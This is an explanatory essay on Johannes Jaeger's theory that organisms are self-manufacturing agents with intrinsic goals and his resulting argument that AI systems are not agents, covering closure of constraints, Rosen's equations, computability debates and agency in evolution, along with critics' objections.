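# Johannes Jaeger's theory of organisms as agents and his case against machine agency

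## What Jaeger claims and the ideas he builds on

Johannes Jaeger is an evolutionary systems biologist and philosopher of biology who works in Vienna. He holds that every living thing, even a bacterium, is an agent, meaning that it starts its own actions in pursuit of its own goals. He argues that organisms have such goals because they make themselves. An organism continually produces, assembles and repairs its own parts, and it dies if it stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for it even if no one has given it a goal. In his view, an algorithm does not make itself. People write it, supply its data and hardware, and set its target, so everything it does serves their goals.

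Jaeger concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer, however capable the software. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, proposes dropping the term and calling the whole field "algorithmic mimicry". He bases his argument on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization". He grants that an algorithm can select among tasks without supervision and can contain a model of part of the physical world, but he argues that its goals still come from a person. Computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, cite the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. That definition covers both bacteria and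 chatbots because it doesn't specify where an agent's goals come from, which is what matters to Jaeger.

Jaeger's account of agency is separate from his forecasts about AI. In 2023 he thought it extremely unlikely that algorithmic research would ever produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the breadth of human intelligence, but one can accept his account and reject that forecast. The account also does not rule out artificial agents forever. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, he said that people will probably build sentient machines at some point, and that these would then be living systems and no longer machines.

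According to the Complexity Science Hub's page *Johannes Jäger*, Jaeger trained as a geneticist of the fruit fly *Drosophila* and as a modeller of the networks through which genes regulate one another; he later directed the Konrad Lorenz Institute for Evolution and Cognition Research near Vienna. He headed a laboratory at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona from 2008 to 2015, according to his FEBS Network profile, *Johannes Jaeger*. He told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, that he thinks of his present work as biology done with philosophical methods.

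The theory is spread over several papers. The 2022 paper, written with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, contrasts organisms with AI agents. The 2023 paper is the fullest statement on AI. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues including the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, gives the most detailed version of the biology. Jaeger is also writing a book online, *Beyond the Age of Machines*. In July 2026 he said on Brain Inspired that he had finished the philosophical part but had not yet reached the part on the organism, so for now the biological argument is in the papers. A short second book, *The Trouble with Agency*, is under contract.

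### Natural agency

Jaeger and colleagues define natural agency as an organism's power to start actions according to norms that come from within it. An organism starts an action when part of the cause is its own organization, so that its surroundings do not fully determine what it does. A norm is a standard by which an outcome counts as good or bad for the organism. The most basic norm, which all organisms share, is that whatever keeps the organism alive is the right thing to do.

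A bacterium is the usual example. It swims up a gradient of sugar or away from a toxin by altering how often its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, change their motion. Jaeger and colleagues insist that it has no intentions or awareness. Its responses are evolved habits, with little flexibility and few alternatives. They count as action because they serve the bacterium's continued existence and can fail to do so, since sometimes there is no food at the top of the gradient.

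So calling bacteria agents does not attribute minds to them. Roli and colleagues use "choice" to mean that a system selects one behaviour from a repertoire, and they reserve "cognition" for creatures with at least a primitive nervous system. Others in the same tradition treat all life as cognitive. Jaeger regards cognition and consciousness as later elaborations of agency. He claims that AI systems lack the agency a bacterium has, and infers that they lack cognition and consciousness too.

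In the 2026 interview on Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that an agent causes its own behaviour and could in theory have done otherwise, a condition that is not in the written definition. He argued that bacteria meet this condition because more complex life descends from something like them, so some ancestor must once have done something unexpected. This inference is weak, because a mutation can give a lineage a new behaviour without any individual bacterium ever having had an alternative open to it. It is safer to hold him to the 2024 definition, since there he and his co-authors say that natural agency does not primarily depend on indeterminism.

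Jaeger also distinguishes natural agency from agency that is merely a useful way of talking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. One can predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win, and the prediction works whether or not the program wants anything. The biologist Ernst Mayr used the word teleonomy for behaviour directed towards a goal by a program, above all the genetic program, and he meant it to free biology from talk of purposes in nature. Jaeger and colleagues object that such accounts let biologists speak of agency while still believing that only lower-level mechanisms are real. Their own position, which they call agential emergentism, is that agency is a real property and the one that separates the living from the non-living.

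The label "as if" is a little unfair to both Mayr and Dennett. Mayr thought that the programs were real and directed behaviour. Dennett held that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, so he saw no difference between such a system and one that really has beliefs. Jaeger therefore needs a property that organisms have and chess programs lack, and that does not depend on how well anyone can predict either of them, and he proposes self-manufacture.

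### Algorithms and machines

For Jaeger, an algorithm is a sequence of precisely defined logical or mathematical operations that reliably performs some computation. His definition is broader than the one computer scientists often use. An algorithm need not halt, it may run parallel threads as long as the order in which they interact is well defined, and it may choose its next operation at random from a given set. The definition therefore covers a neural network that samples its output at random. His reference point is the universal Turing machine, an abstract device Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules and, on the usual view, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by rote.

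Jaeger also uses "machine" as a technical term. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, he calls a system a machine if it corresponds to a Turing machine, so that an algorithm can describe it fully. He adds that machines are the small subset of mechanisms on which an external agent has imposed a purpose. A lawn mower is a machine because it was designed to carry out the rote procedure of mowing a lawn. A waterfall is a mechanism but not a machine, because nobody designed it for a purpose.

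Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical process is a computation. If that is right, a bacterium is a machine in the first sense, whether or not anyone designed it. Jaeger replies that Turing's theory describes how people calculate with symbols, and that symbols have meaning only for a living agent who uses them. On his view, a waterfall computes nothing, even though we can simulate one on a computer.

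This definition alone settles part of the dispute over AI. If a machine's purpose comes from outside by definition, then no machine has goals of its own, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition doesn't settle whether a given AI system is a machine in this sense and has to remain one. Jaeger argues that it is and does, by contrasting how organisms and algorithms come to exist, how they are embodied, and what kind of world they face.

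### Kantian wholes

The contrast between organism and machine is much older than computing. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant described organisms as natural purposes, which must meet two conditions. Their parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, as is also true of a watch, and the parts must produce one another, which a watch's parts do not. Kant observed that one gear moves the next but does not make it. A watch does not replace a missing gear, repair itself or produce other watches, because the cause of its parts lies outside it, in the watchmaker.

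A heart exists both for the sake of the body and by means of it, whereas the gear exists for the sake of the watch but is made in a workshop. The heart grew inside the body, and the two keep each other alive. It pumps blood to the lungs, gut and kidneys, which would die without it. The heart muscle would die if those organs didn't load the blood with oxygen and nutrients and clear it of waste. This mutual dependence also gives a way to tell what a heart is for. A heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps, but only the pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart.

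Stuart Kauffman's term for such a system is a "Kantian whole". In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview in Noema, he defines it as a whole that exists for and by means of its parts. Roli and colleagues instead describe parts that exist for and by means of the whole, and the example of the heart shows that the dependence runs both ways. Jaeger uses Kauffman's term in the paper he wrote with Kauffman. In the 2023 paper, he makes the point using the terms autopoiesis, which means self-manufacture, and organizational closure, which means that the parts of a system produce and maintain one another.

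Kant treated purpose as a guide to our judgment and did not conclude that organisms have purposes. He thought that we cannot make sense of a bird's wing without asking what it is for, and that asking leads us to causes we would otherwise miss, but that it does not give us knowledge of purposes in nature. He also thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered.

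Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela rejected this restraint in their paper "Life after Kant" (2002). They argued that a living thing exists only as long as it keeps itself going, so it has a stake in what happens to it, and its purposes are facts about it. Varela had changed his mind since the 1970s, when he and Humberto Maturana, who together introduced the idea of autopoiesis, described living systems as machines without purpose. The philosophers of biology who have since developed the organisational approach side with the later Varela. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* distinguishes two things they might achieve. They might justify talk of purpose as a valid form of explanation in biology, or they might show that organisms really are purposive. If the approach succeeds, it does both, and reconciles mechanism with purpose "not in thought, but in reality".

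Biochemists can now trace much of the self-production that Kant thought beyond explanation, which favours the realists. But a Kantian can accept all of the biochemistry and still ask what the word "purpose" adds to it. Biochemistry can show that certain processes sustain one another, but no list of reactions obviously contains the further claim that it is *good* for the system if they continue. Jaeger and colleagues answer that in a system that makes itself, the thing that does the producing and the end that the producing serves are the same. Readers who find this illuminating and readers who find it a stipulation will probably not persuade each other. Jaeger's case against machine agency needs the realist reading, because if Kant was right, the purposes of a bacterium belong to our way of studying it, and natural agency comes closer to the "as if" kind that Jaeger set out to replace.

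### What he takes from others

Jaeger regards the study of biological organization as a field of separate schools and mavericks, and he wants to join their results. His main debts are these:

- From Robert Rosen, the idea that an organism contains the makers of its own parts, and the conjecture that no algorithm can therefore capture it completely.
- From Maturana and Varela, autopoiesis.
- From Kauffman, besides the Kantian whole, the point that an organism must do physical work to rebuild the very structures that channel its work.
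- From the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, an account of autonomy with two sides, self-maintenance and the regulation of exchanges with the surroundings.
- From the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, a model of how a cell manufactures itself.
- From Denis Walsh, the view that an organism's goals, abilities and opportunities shape one another, and a theory of evolution that starts from there.

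The list also reflects what Jaeger finds wrong with Rosen, whom he relies on most. On Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that Rosen's diagram of the organism did not fit a real cell, and Hofmeyr supplied one that does. Rosen also took no interest in what an organism does in its surroundings, so Jaeger draws on Walsh for that. The diagrams show what produces what inside a cell, but Jaeger says researchers are still working out how to turn them into models of a cell's behaviour over time.

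## How an organism makes itself and so comes to have goals

### Constraints and closure

Jaeger separates processes from constraints so that he can identify self-manufacture without first assuming that organisms have goals. A process is any physical or chemical change, such as a reaction or the flow of blood. A constraint channels a process and stays the same while that process runs. For example, an enzyme speeds up one of many possible reactions and is unchanged afterwards. Blood vessels direct the blood and keep their shape from one heartbeat to the next.

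No constraint in a living body lasts forever, so whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme molecule may catalyse thousands of reactions in a second, but over hours or days it breaks down and the cell has to make another. It is therefore a constraint on fast reactions and a product of protein synthesis, which is slower. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, constrain this synthesis. They also decay, and the cell needs enzymes to make new ones.

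Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, call this kind of mutual dependence closure. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps to produce or maintain at least one other. Enzymes and ribosomes meet both conditions. Any finite set that meets them must contain a loop, because if you trace the dependence backwards from one constraint to the next, you eventually reach one you have already visited. Only the constraints form a closed set, while food, heat and waste pass through the organism all the time.

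That flow supplies the energy for repairs. Kauffman pointed out that energy does useful work only when a constraint channels its release. Hot gas in the open spreads in all directions, but in a cylinder it pushes a piston. Building the cylinder also takes work. A cell builds its own constraints. Its enzymes and membranes channel the energy released from food, and the cell uses some of that energy to build more enzymes and membranes. Without a supply of energy, these constraints decay and nothing replaces them. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) traces the idea of closure back to this "work-constraint cycle".

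A candle flame also keeps itself going, up to a point. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax and creates an air current that brings in oxygen. But the flame doesn't make the wick, and it burns the wick up. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes flames from organisms because a flame does not produce and repair the constraints that sustain it. Even if the air current counts as a constraint that the flame produces, closure requires at least two constraints that maintain each other.

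The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure still fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson treats a theoretical model as if it were a definition. Models are less precise so that they can be more general, and Rider thinks biologists should judge this one by how well it guides experiments and simulations. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it doesn't help Jaeger much. He and his co-authors hold that self-manufacture marks a sharp break between living and non-living systems, and a deliberately general model need not include one.

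Ecosystems pose a similar difficulty for a theory that reserves agency for organisms. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is very unlikely outside biology, but they allow that an ecosystem might have it and so have purposes.

### Hofmeyr's cell

Enzymes and ribosomes form a small loop, and Hofmeyr's model describes a whole cell as a loop of three activities. First, the cell turns nutrients into building blocks and links these into proteins, nucleic acids and lipids. Second, new proteins, which are chains of amino acids, fold into the shapes they need to function as enzymes and transporters, and larger structures such as ribosomes and membranes assemble. This requires the right internal milieu, meaning the acidity, salts and other conditions inside the cell. Third, transporters in the membrane keep the milieu from drifting by bringing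 in nutrients, regulating the salts and removing waste. The transporters are themselves proteins that the cell synthesised and that folded in its milieu.

| Activity | What it supplies | What it depends on | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Protein chains, nucleic acids, lipids | Nutrients from transport; enzymes and ribosomes that took shape in the milieu | Nothing replaces worn-out enzymes and transporters, so transport fails and the milieu drifts |
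| Internal milieu | Conditions for folding and assembly | Transport, which keeps salts and acidity within limits | New chains misfold, and synthesis and transport run out of working proteins |
| Transport | Nutrients, steady salts, removal of waste | Lipids and protein chains from synthesis; the milieu in which they form a working membrane | Synthesis starves, and the milieu changes until proteins no longer fold |

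Human red blood cells illustrate the first row. They lose their nucleus and ribosomes as they mature, so they can't replace their proteins, and they last about four months.

The milieu is unusual among the parts of the loop because it can't be isolated from the cell. The genome doesn't encode it. Genes fix the order of the amino acids, but a protein's shape also depends on the milieu in which it folds. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that biological organization belongs to the whole cell and that studying the parts separately won't reveal it. The milieu is a set of molecules at certain concentrations, as a reductionist could point out, but those concentrations stay within limits only because the rest of the cell keeps them there, so an explanation of them has to include the rest of the loop.

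None of the three activities can begin until the others are running. Hofmeyr calls this the starting problem, in contrast to Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. A new cell escapes the starting problem because it inherits a running system from its parent, but the first cells had no such parent. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that closure is all-or-nothing, and that a gradual accumulation of mechanical components therefore cannot produce it. This doesn't follow, because a chain is also either open or closed into a ring, yet it can be closed by adding one link at a time.

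### From closure to goals

The activity that rebuilds an organism can succeed or fail, regardless of what any observer wants. A cell fails, for example, if it lets a poison build up instead of pumping it out. Jaeger uses this distinction to get from closure to the basic norm of staying alive, which he also counts as the organism's first intrinsic goal.

Some organisms act against this norm. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it. Jaeger answers that most such sacrifices benefit offspring or relatives, and he treats human suicide as a special case in which a person has to overcome a strong instinct. This explains why bees sting, but it relies on natural selection, whereas the norm was supposed to come from the organism's present organization. That organization doesn't obviously make the survival of the hive one of the bee's goals.

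The philosopher Fulda raises a deeper objection in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, arguing that closure shows where agents fit among physical causes but doesn't explain their goals. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. The goal of catching the gazelle explains this pattern. It also makes some moves correct and others mistaken, because given that goal, the cheetah *has* to turn left when the gazelle jumps left. A full description of which constraint maintains which would include only causes and effects, without mentioning goals. In that case the goal explains nothing, and the account makes agency unnecessary even though it was meant to show that agency is real.

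Fulda thinks that Walsh's approach has the opposite fault. Walsh starts from behaviour that reaches the same end by different routes as conditions change, and he explains it by the organism's goals. But he doesn't say what kind of physical system can behave like that. Fulda proposes that biologists first identify agents by their behaviour and accept goals as a basic part of the explanation, then use closure to explain how such systems are physically possible.

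This suits Jaeger, who already combines the two approaches, but closure now has to explain only what makes a goal the system's own, not what produces the norm. Behaviour alone can't explain this, since a guided missile also corrects its course when the target moves. Fulda distinguishes the missile from the cheetah by saying that the missile's designers set its goal. Closure explains the difference fairly well, because a cheetah has to catch prey to stay alive, whereas a missile destroys itself when it hits its target.

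Without further argument, self-maintenance supports only a conditional norm: if the cell is to persist, it must get rid of the poison. Kantians and realists disagree about whether persistence is also good for the cell, and *Life as Plasmas* sides with the realists.

### Acting on the surroundings

Closure is not enough for agency, as *A Matter of Time* also argues. An organism that only rebuilt its own insides would run out of food, so it also has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Jaeger treats this as a second requirement for agency. The cilia of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, show how the two requirements connect. Metabolism builds and powers these hair-like threads, but they work outside the cell, where they propel it towards food or sweep food towards it.

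To act well, an organism has to anticipate what it will need. Bacteria such as *E. coli* do this when they climb a nutrient gradient. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell swims straight for longer before it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. On average, this moves it towards higher concentrations, where there is usually more food.

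Jaeger and colleagues, following Rosen, call such a mechanism a predictive internal model. It contains no picture of the surroundings. It spread because ancestors that responded this way tended to survive. The model is part of the cell as it is now, so nothing in the future acts on the present. A model can affect behaviour by changing which action the organism selects or what the organism senses.

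A habit that natural selection has produced is a "prediction" only in a loose sense, and organisms are not the only systems that anticipate in this sense. Jaeger and colleagues say that economies do too, since people's forecasts of a market change the market. Anticipation alone therefore doesn't make a system an agent. It matters in combination with closure, because an organism that can die has something to lose if its prediction fails. Jaeger and colleagues go further and say that a system that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act.

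### Rosen's equations

Rosen tried to put closure into mathematics. He started from the equation *b* = *f*(*a*). If someone asks why *b* came about, there are two answers: because of the input *a*, which Rosen called the material cause, and because of *f*, the efficient cause that turned *a* into *b*. In physics, the further question "why *f*?" has no answer except that this is a law of nature. In an organism, *f* includes the enzymes, and the organism makes those itself. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write Rosen's scheme as three equations:

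- **Metabolism:** *B* = *f*(*A*). The enzymes *f* turn nutrients *A* into products *B*.
- **Repair:** *f* = Φ(*B*). A repair system Φ uses those products to replace the enzymes.
- **Replication:** Φ = *B*(*f*). The products, acting on *f*, replace the repair system.

"Replication" in the third equation means the making of Φ, not the copying of DNA. If Φ needed a separate maker, that maker would need its own maker, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having *B*, which the system already makes, produce Φ. Every efficient cause is then also a product of the system, a condition he called closure to efficient causation.

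Rosen's idea of closure is easier to accept than his derivation of it. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) consider it uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, but they report much confusion about the logic Rosen used to close the loop. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that the replication mapping doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's construction, and recommends treating closure as a postulate about living systems.

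*Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that Rosen also left out what Aristotle called the formal cause, which makes a thing the particular thing it is. A statue's formal cause is its shape, and a protein's is largely the gene sequence that determines which amino acids a ribosome joins. Hofmeyr added formal causes to Rosen's scheme and called the result a fabrication-assembly system. All its efficient causes come from within the system, but their form can change. A mutation can alter an enzyme while the loop stays closed, so the cells Hofmeyr describes can vary and evolve.

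### Can a computer capture a closed system?

Rosen tried to support his conjecture that no algorithm can completely capture such a system by assuming the opposite and deriving an absurdity. He argued that in a computable model, each occurrence of a component is a separate state of the machine, so the model can always be divided into distinct pieces. In a closed loop built from such pieces, each piece requires another before it, so the definition never ends. A Turing machine has to halt with an answer after finitely many steps, so none can compute the loop.

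Mossio, Longo and Stewart answered with a program. They used the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that can compute everything a Turing machine can. In it, the same expression can be a function in one place and an input in another, so *B* can play both its roles. If we write *fA* for *f* applied to *A* and substitute the first and third equations into the second, we get one equation with one unknown:

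*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

Let *G* be the operation that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). We need an *f* that *G* leaves unchanged, called a fixed point of *G*. The λ-calculus has a standard operator, Y, that constructs a fixed point for any expression. So *f* = Y*G* is a solution, and *B* and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, *f* outputs a program *B*, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs *f* again.

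The regress that worried Rosen remains. Evaluating this *f* requires evaluating *f* first, so the computation never halts. Mossio and colleagues reply that a process can run forever and still be computable. A short program can specify an endless process exactly, and the theory of computation depends on such programs.

Rosen's defenders also argue that closure is impredicative, and that nothing impredicative is computable. An impredicative definition defines a thing in terms of a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's loop is merely circular, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. One of them, System F, has served as a basis for designing programming languages. This matters for Jaeger, who gives the collective impredicativity of organisms as the reason every simulation of them must be incomplete.

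Walter Fontana and Leo Buss had already produced something like closure in a computer. In "The arrival of the fittest" (1994), they filled a simulated flask with λ-calculus expressions and paired them at random, with one expression in each pair acting on the other to make a third. Expressions that copied themselves tended to take over. When Fontana and Buss ruled out copying, groups emerged whose members kept producing one another. No programmer had written these groups in advance, although people had written the rules for the interactions.

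Jaeger accepts all of this. He says that algorithms can definitely imitate self-manufacture at some level, citing Fontana and Buss as well as Mossio and colleagues. But he denies that any such simulation can capture everything an organism might do or evolve into. Mossio and colleagues do not rule out his view. They say that their solution proves only that computable closure exists, and that the solution itself has no particular biological interest. They suspect that a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic dynamics, though they know of no formal argument for this.

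They also agree with Rosen that a computer cannot model closure in his strict sense of "model". In such a model, unlike in a simulation, whatever does the producing has to match whatever does it in the organism. But in a Turing machine, the reading head does all the producing, and no program makes the head that reads it.

Time is another weak point in Rosen's argument. The enzyme that a ribosome makes today is not the one that helped to build that ribosome, so in a real cell the circle is more like a spiral. Rosen's equations treat *f* as a single timeless object. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument assumes living systems do not depend on time or on their material. He finds that it fails once the equations include time. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living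 Systems*, also think that time removes the paradoxes of self-reference. They agree with Rosen that conventional mathematics and computing are poorly suited to systems that change their own rules, but they take this as a reason to develop better formal tools, including self-modifying algorithms.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has proved the conjecture. Jaeger and colleagues call it a conjecture and, in the same sentence, credit Rosen with showing it "in a mathematically rigorous manner". *From Maps to Metabolism* reports that Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie completed the proofs, and that a closed system cannot be decomposed into separate parts. Concluding that such a system is uncomputable also requires Rosen's premise that every computable model can be decomposed in this way. If "model" has its strict sense, the conclusion is close to a truism about computers. If the conclusion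 means that no program can compute a closed loop, the λ-calculus solution is a counterexample.

Jaeger's own version of the claim, which is about the full potential of an organism, is neither proved nor refuted. It is hard to test because he doesn't say what a complete simulation would have to include, and simulations of nonliving things such as waterfalls leave things out too. His account of goals doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, because even a program that simulated a cell perfectly would not repair the chips it ran on.

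## Why evolution needs organisms that act

Jaeger's case for natural agency also draws on evolution. He holds that natural selection works only on systems that are agents or have agents among their parts.

The usual conditions for natural selection, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970, don't mention agents. Individuals in a population differ in their traits (variation), offspring tend to share their parents' traits (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential fitness). Richard Dawkins later argued that selection ultimately acts on genes. He called them replicators, meaning structures that persist across generations through copying, and he treated organisms as the vehicles that genes build. Jaeger thinks copying alone can't sustain evolution.

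### From replicators to agents

His argument has six steps:

1. Selection needs the right amount of heritable variation. If copies differ too much from the original, a useful variant disappears before it can spread. If they hardly differ, selection has nothing to work on.
2. A molecule that only serves as a template for copies varies too much. Suppose that each unit of a sequence has a probability *q* of coming out right, that the sequence has *L* units, and that it makes σ times as many copies as its rivals. A share *q*^*L* of those copies is free of errors, so the sequence persists only if σ*q*^*L* is greater than 1. For small error rates, *L* must therefore stay below about ln σ / (1 − *q*). With one error per hundred units and σ = 3, the limit is about 110 units, too few to encode an enzyme that corrects copying errors. So a large genome needs proofreading enzymes, and proofreading enzymes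 need a large genome. This is Eigen's paradox, after the chemist Manfred Eigen.
3. Chemical networks without genes vary too little. In Kauffman's autocatalytic sets, products of the network catalyse every reaction in it. No long sequence is necessary, so Eigen's paradox doesn't arise. But reactions that don't help to sustain the network die out, and it settles into one stable state.
4. Evolution therefore needs what the philosopher of biology James Griesemer calls a reproducer. A reproducer passes on organized material, as a dividing bacterium passes on membrane and ribosomes, and its offspring have to develop. Griesemer defines development broadly, as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. A new bacterium develops in this sense when it grows and copies its DNA. The cell that does this also contains the enzymes that correct copying errors.
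5. Development requires organizational continuity. The closure that keeps a parent alive has to continue without a break into its offspring.
6. A system that maintains closure and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings is an agent. Every system that can evolve by natural selection is therefore an agent or contains agents.

An egg cell illustrates the continuity between mother and offspring. The mother's body produces the egg and keeps it alive, and the offspring's organization then develops from the egg's. The structure changes along the way, and so does almost all the matter, but a closed system never has to start from nothing. On this view, reproduction differs from growth only in that it ends with more than one organized system.

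Jaeger therefore adds ontogenesis to Lewontin's conditions. He uses the word for all the regulation, from metabolism to behaviour, by which an organism becomes able to reproduce.

| Condition | Lewontin | Jaeger |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ in their traits | They can differ only in ways that preserve closure, within a life and across generations |
| Heredity | Offspring resemble their parents | The parent's functional organization continues in the offspring |
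| Differential fitness | Some variants leave more offspring | The same |
| Ontogenesis | No such condition | Each generation has to acquire the capacity to reproduce |

The chemical steps in Jaeger's argument support less than he concludes from them. Sequences shorter than Eigen's limit can still evolve. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, because shorter molecules took less time to copy. The RNA evolved without an organism in the tube, although the enzyme came from infected cells.

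Another way past the limit doesn't obviously involve agents. In a model by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, replicating molecules share small compartments that grow and divide. By chance, some new compartments receive a better mix of molecules and grow faster, and selection among compartments makes up for the copying errors. Jaeger reasonably infers that evolvable systems need several levels of organization, but a compartment that grows and divides falls well short of closure. His conditions are more plausible as conditions for evolution that keeps building complex organisms than for natural selection as such.

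Viruses are the obvious test case because they evolve quickly, yet a virus particle has no metabolism and many assemble spontaneously from their components. Jaeger replies that the host cell makes those components and maintains the environment in which they fold. A virus can reproduce only within the host's life cycle, so the system that evolves includes an agent. He says the same of prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and extends the point to ecosystems, cultures and economies.

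This reply works only because the conclusion includes systems that merely *contain* agents. Selection can act on differences between viruses, which are not agents on Jaeger's account. The host's agency is a background condition for the virus's evolution, much as liquid water is. To show that biologists need an agential theory of evolution, Jaeger has to show that what agents do affects the course of evolution.

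### Situated Darwinism

He turns to Denis Walsh for that. The Modern Synthesis, which combined Darwin's theory with Mendel's genetics in the 1930s and 1940s, treats evolution as change in the frequencies of gene variants in a population. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Walsh argues that the synthesis's main defect is giving up Darwin's focus on the organism. He calls his alternative situated Darwinism. According to Buskell and Currie's *Forces, Friction and Fractionation*, its central claim is that the living world is fundamentally about organisms, and organisms are fundamentally purposive.

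Walsh explains what organisms do in terms of their goals, their repertoire of possible actions, and their affordances. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with a given goal. None of these can be specified without the others. Glucose has the same chemical structure everywhere, but Fulda points out that it is a nutrient only for an organism that can metabolise it.

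Jaeger and colleagues use Walsh's example of a paramecium and a porpoise, which both live in water but face different problems in it. One measure of the difference is the Reynolds number, roughly the ratio of a swimmer's inertia to the viscous drag on it. This is about 0.2 for a paramecium 0.2 mm long swimming at 1 mm per second, and about three million for a porpoise 1.5 m long swimming at 2 m per second. A paramecium stops almost as soon as its cilia do, whereas a porpoise keeps gliding. The porpoise therefore benefits from flippers and a streamlined body, while the paramecium has to drill through water that is like syrup at its size.

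Affordances depend on the organism, so they change as its lineage evolves. If a lineage of tiny swimmers grows larger, differences in body shape that hardly mattered before begin to matter, even though the water is the same. Organisms also change their affordances through their behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) gives the example of animals that try a new plant as food. No gene makes them eat that particular plant, but once they do, selection may favour teeth or enzymes that suit it.

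Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for whatever could come next, given what exists now. One of his examples is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that many fish use to control their buoyancy. He says it evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in one. Kauffman argues that no one could have listed such possibilities in advance, and Jaeger and Walsh agree.

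They conclude that explaining evolution requires a different kind of theory. Walsh calls Newtonian mechanics an object theory. A physicist studying the planets can specify all their possible positions and velocities beforehand, then apply laws that the planets do not alter. In an agent theory, the space of possibilities would not be fixed, and organisms would help create the conditions to which they respond. Jaeger calls his own version a very tentative outline. He says it would require models that rewrite their own equations, and biologists do not yet have suitable ones.

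Some of this doesn't depend on agency. The swim bladder opened up new possibilities, but it could have done so through mutation and selection alone, without any fish pursuing a goal. Jaeger also acknowledges that many classic models in evolutionary genetics already include a population and its environment changing each other. The new food is a better example for Walsh because the behaviour comes first, but the idea is old. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described it in the 1890s, and biologists now speak of the Baldwin effect when animals learn a behaviour and selection then favours genes that make it easier or innate.

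Griesemer distinguished perspectives on what evolves, why it evolves and how. Jaeger proposes agency as a fourth perspective, and doesn't claim that it replaces the existing theories. It would be worth having if it led biologists to questions they would miss with the other three.

### The objection that agency explains nothing

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, doubts that evolution needs organisms that act. He wrote papers with Jaeger in 2019 and 2020, and with Matteo Mossio he helped develop the idea of organizational continuity. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) now call agency "a concept without a research program".

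They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. Humans and perhaps some other animals represent goals in their minds. In all other organisms, goal-directedness is simply an adaptation, and natural selection explains it. Mechanisms explain how the behaviour comes about, so there is nothing left for agency to explain. For example, saying that a wound closes because the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't explain which signals start the process, or why it fails in some tissues. Biologists answer such questions by tracing the feedback between molecules, cells and tissues.

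DiFrisco and Gawne treat apparent choices in the same way. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose but has lactose available, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. They describe this as a regulatory network with two stable states, in which the levels of the two sugars determine the outcome. Certain nonliving chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, so this ability can't be what distinguishes agents.

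DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour doesn't reveal which goal a system has. Walsh identifies a goal as a state that a system reaches by many routes and despite disturbances. Multicellular organisms reach death in this way, but it would be absurd to call death their goal. DiFrisco and Gawne also don't think anyone can test whether an organism *as a whole* controls its parts. Experimenters test a cause by changing it and observing the effect, but they can't change a whole cell without changing some part or property of it.

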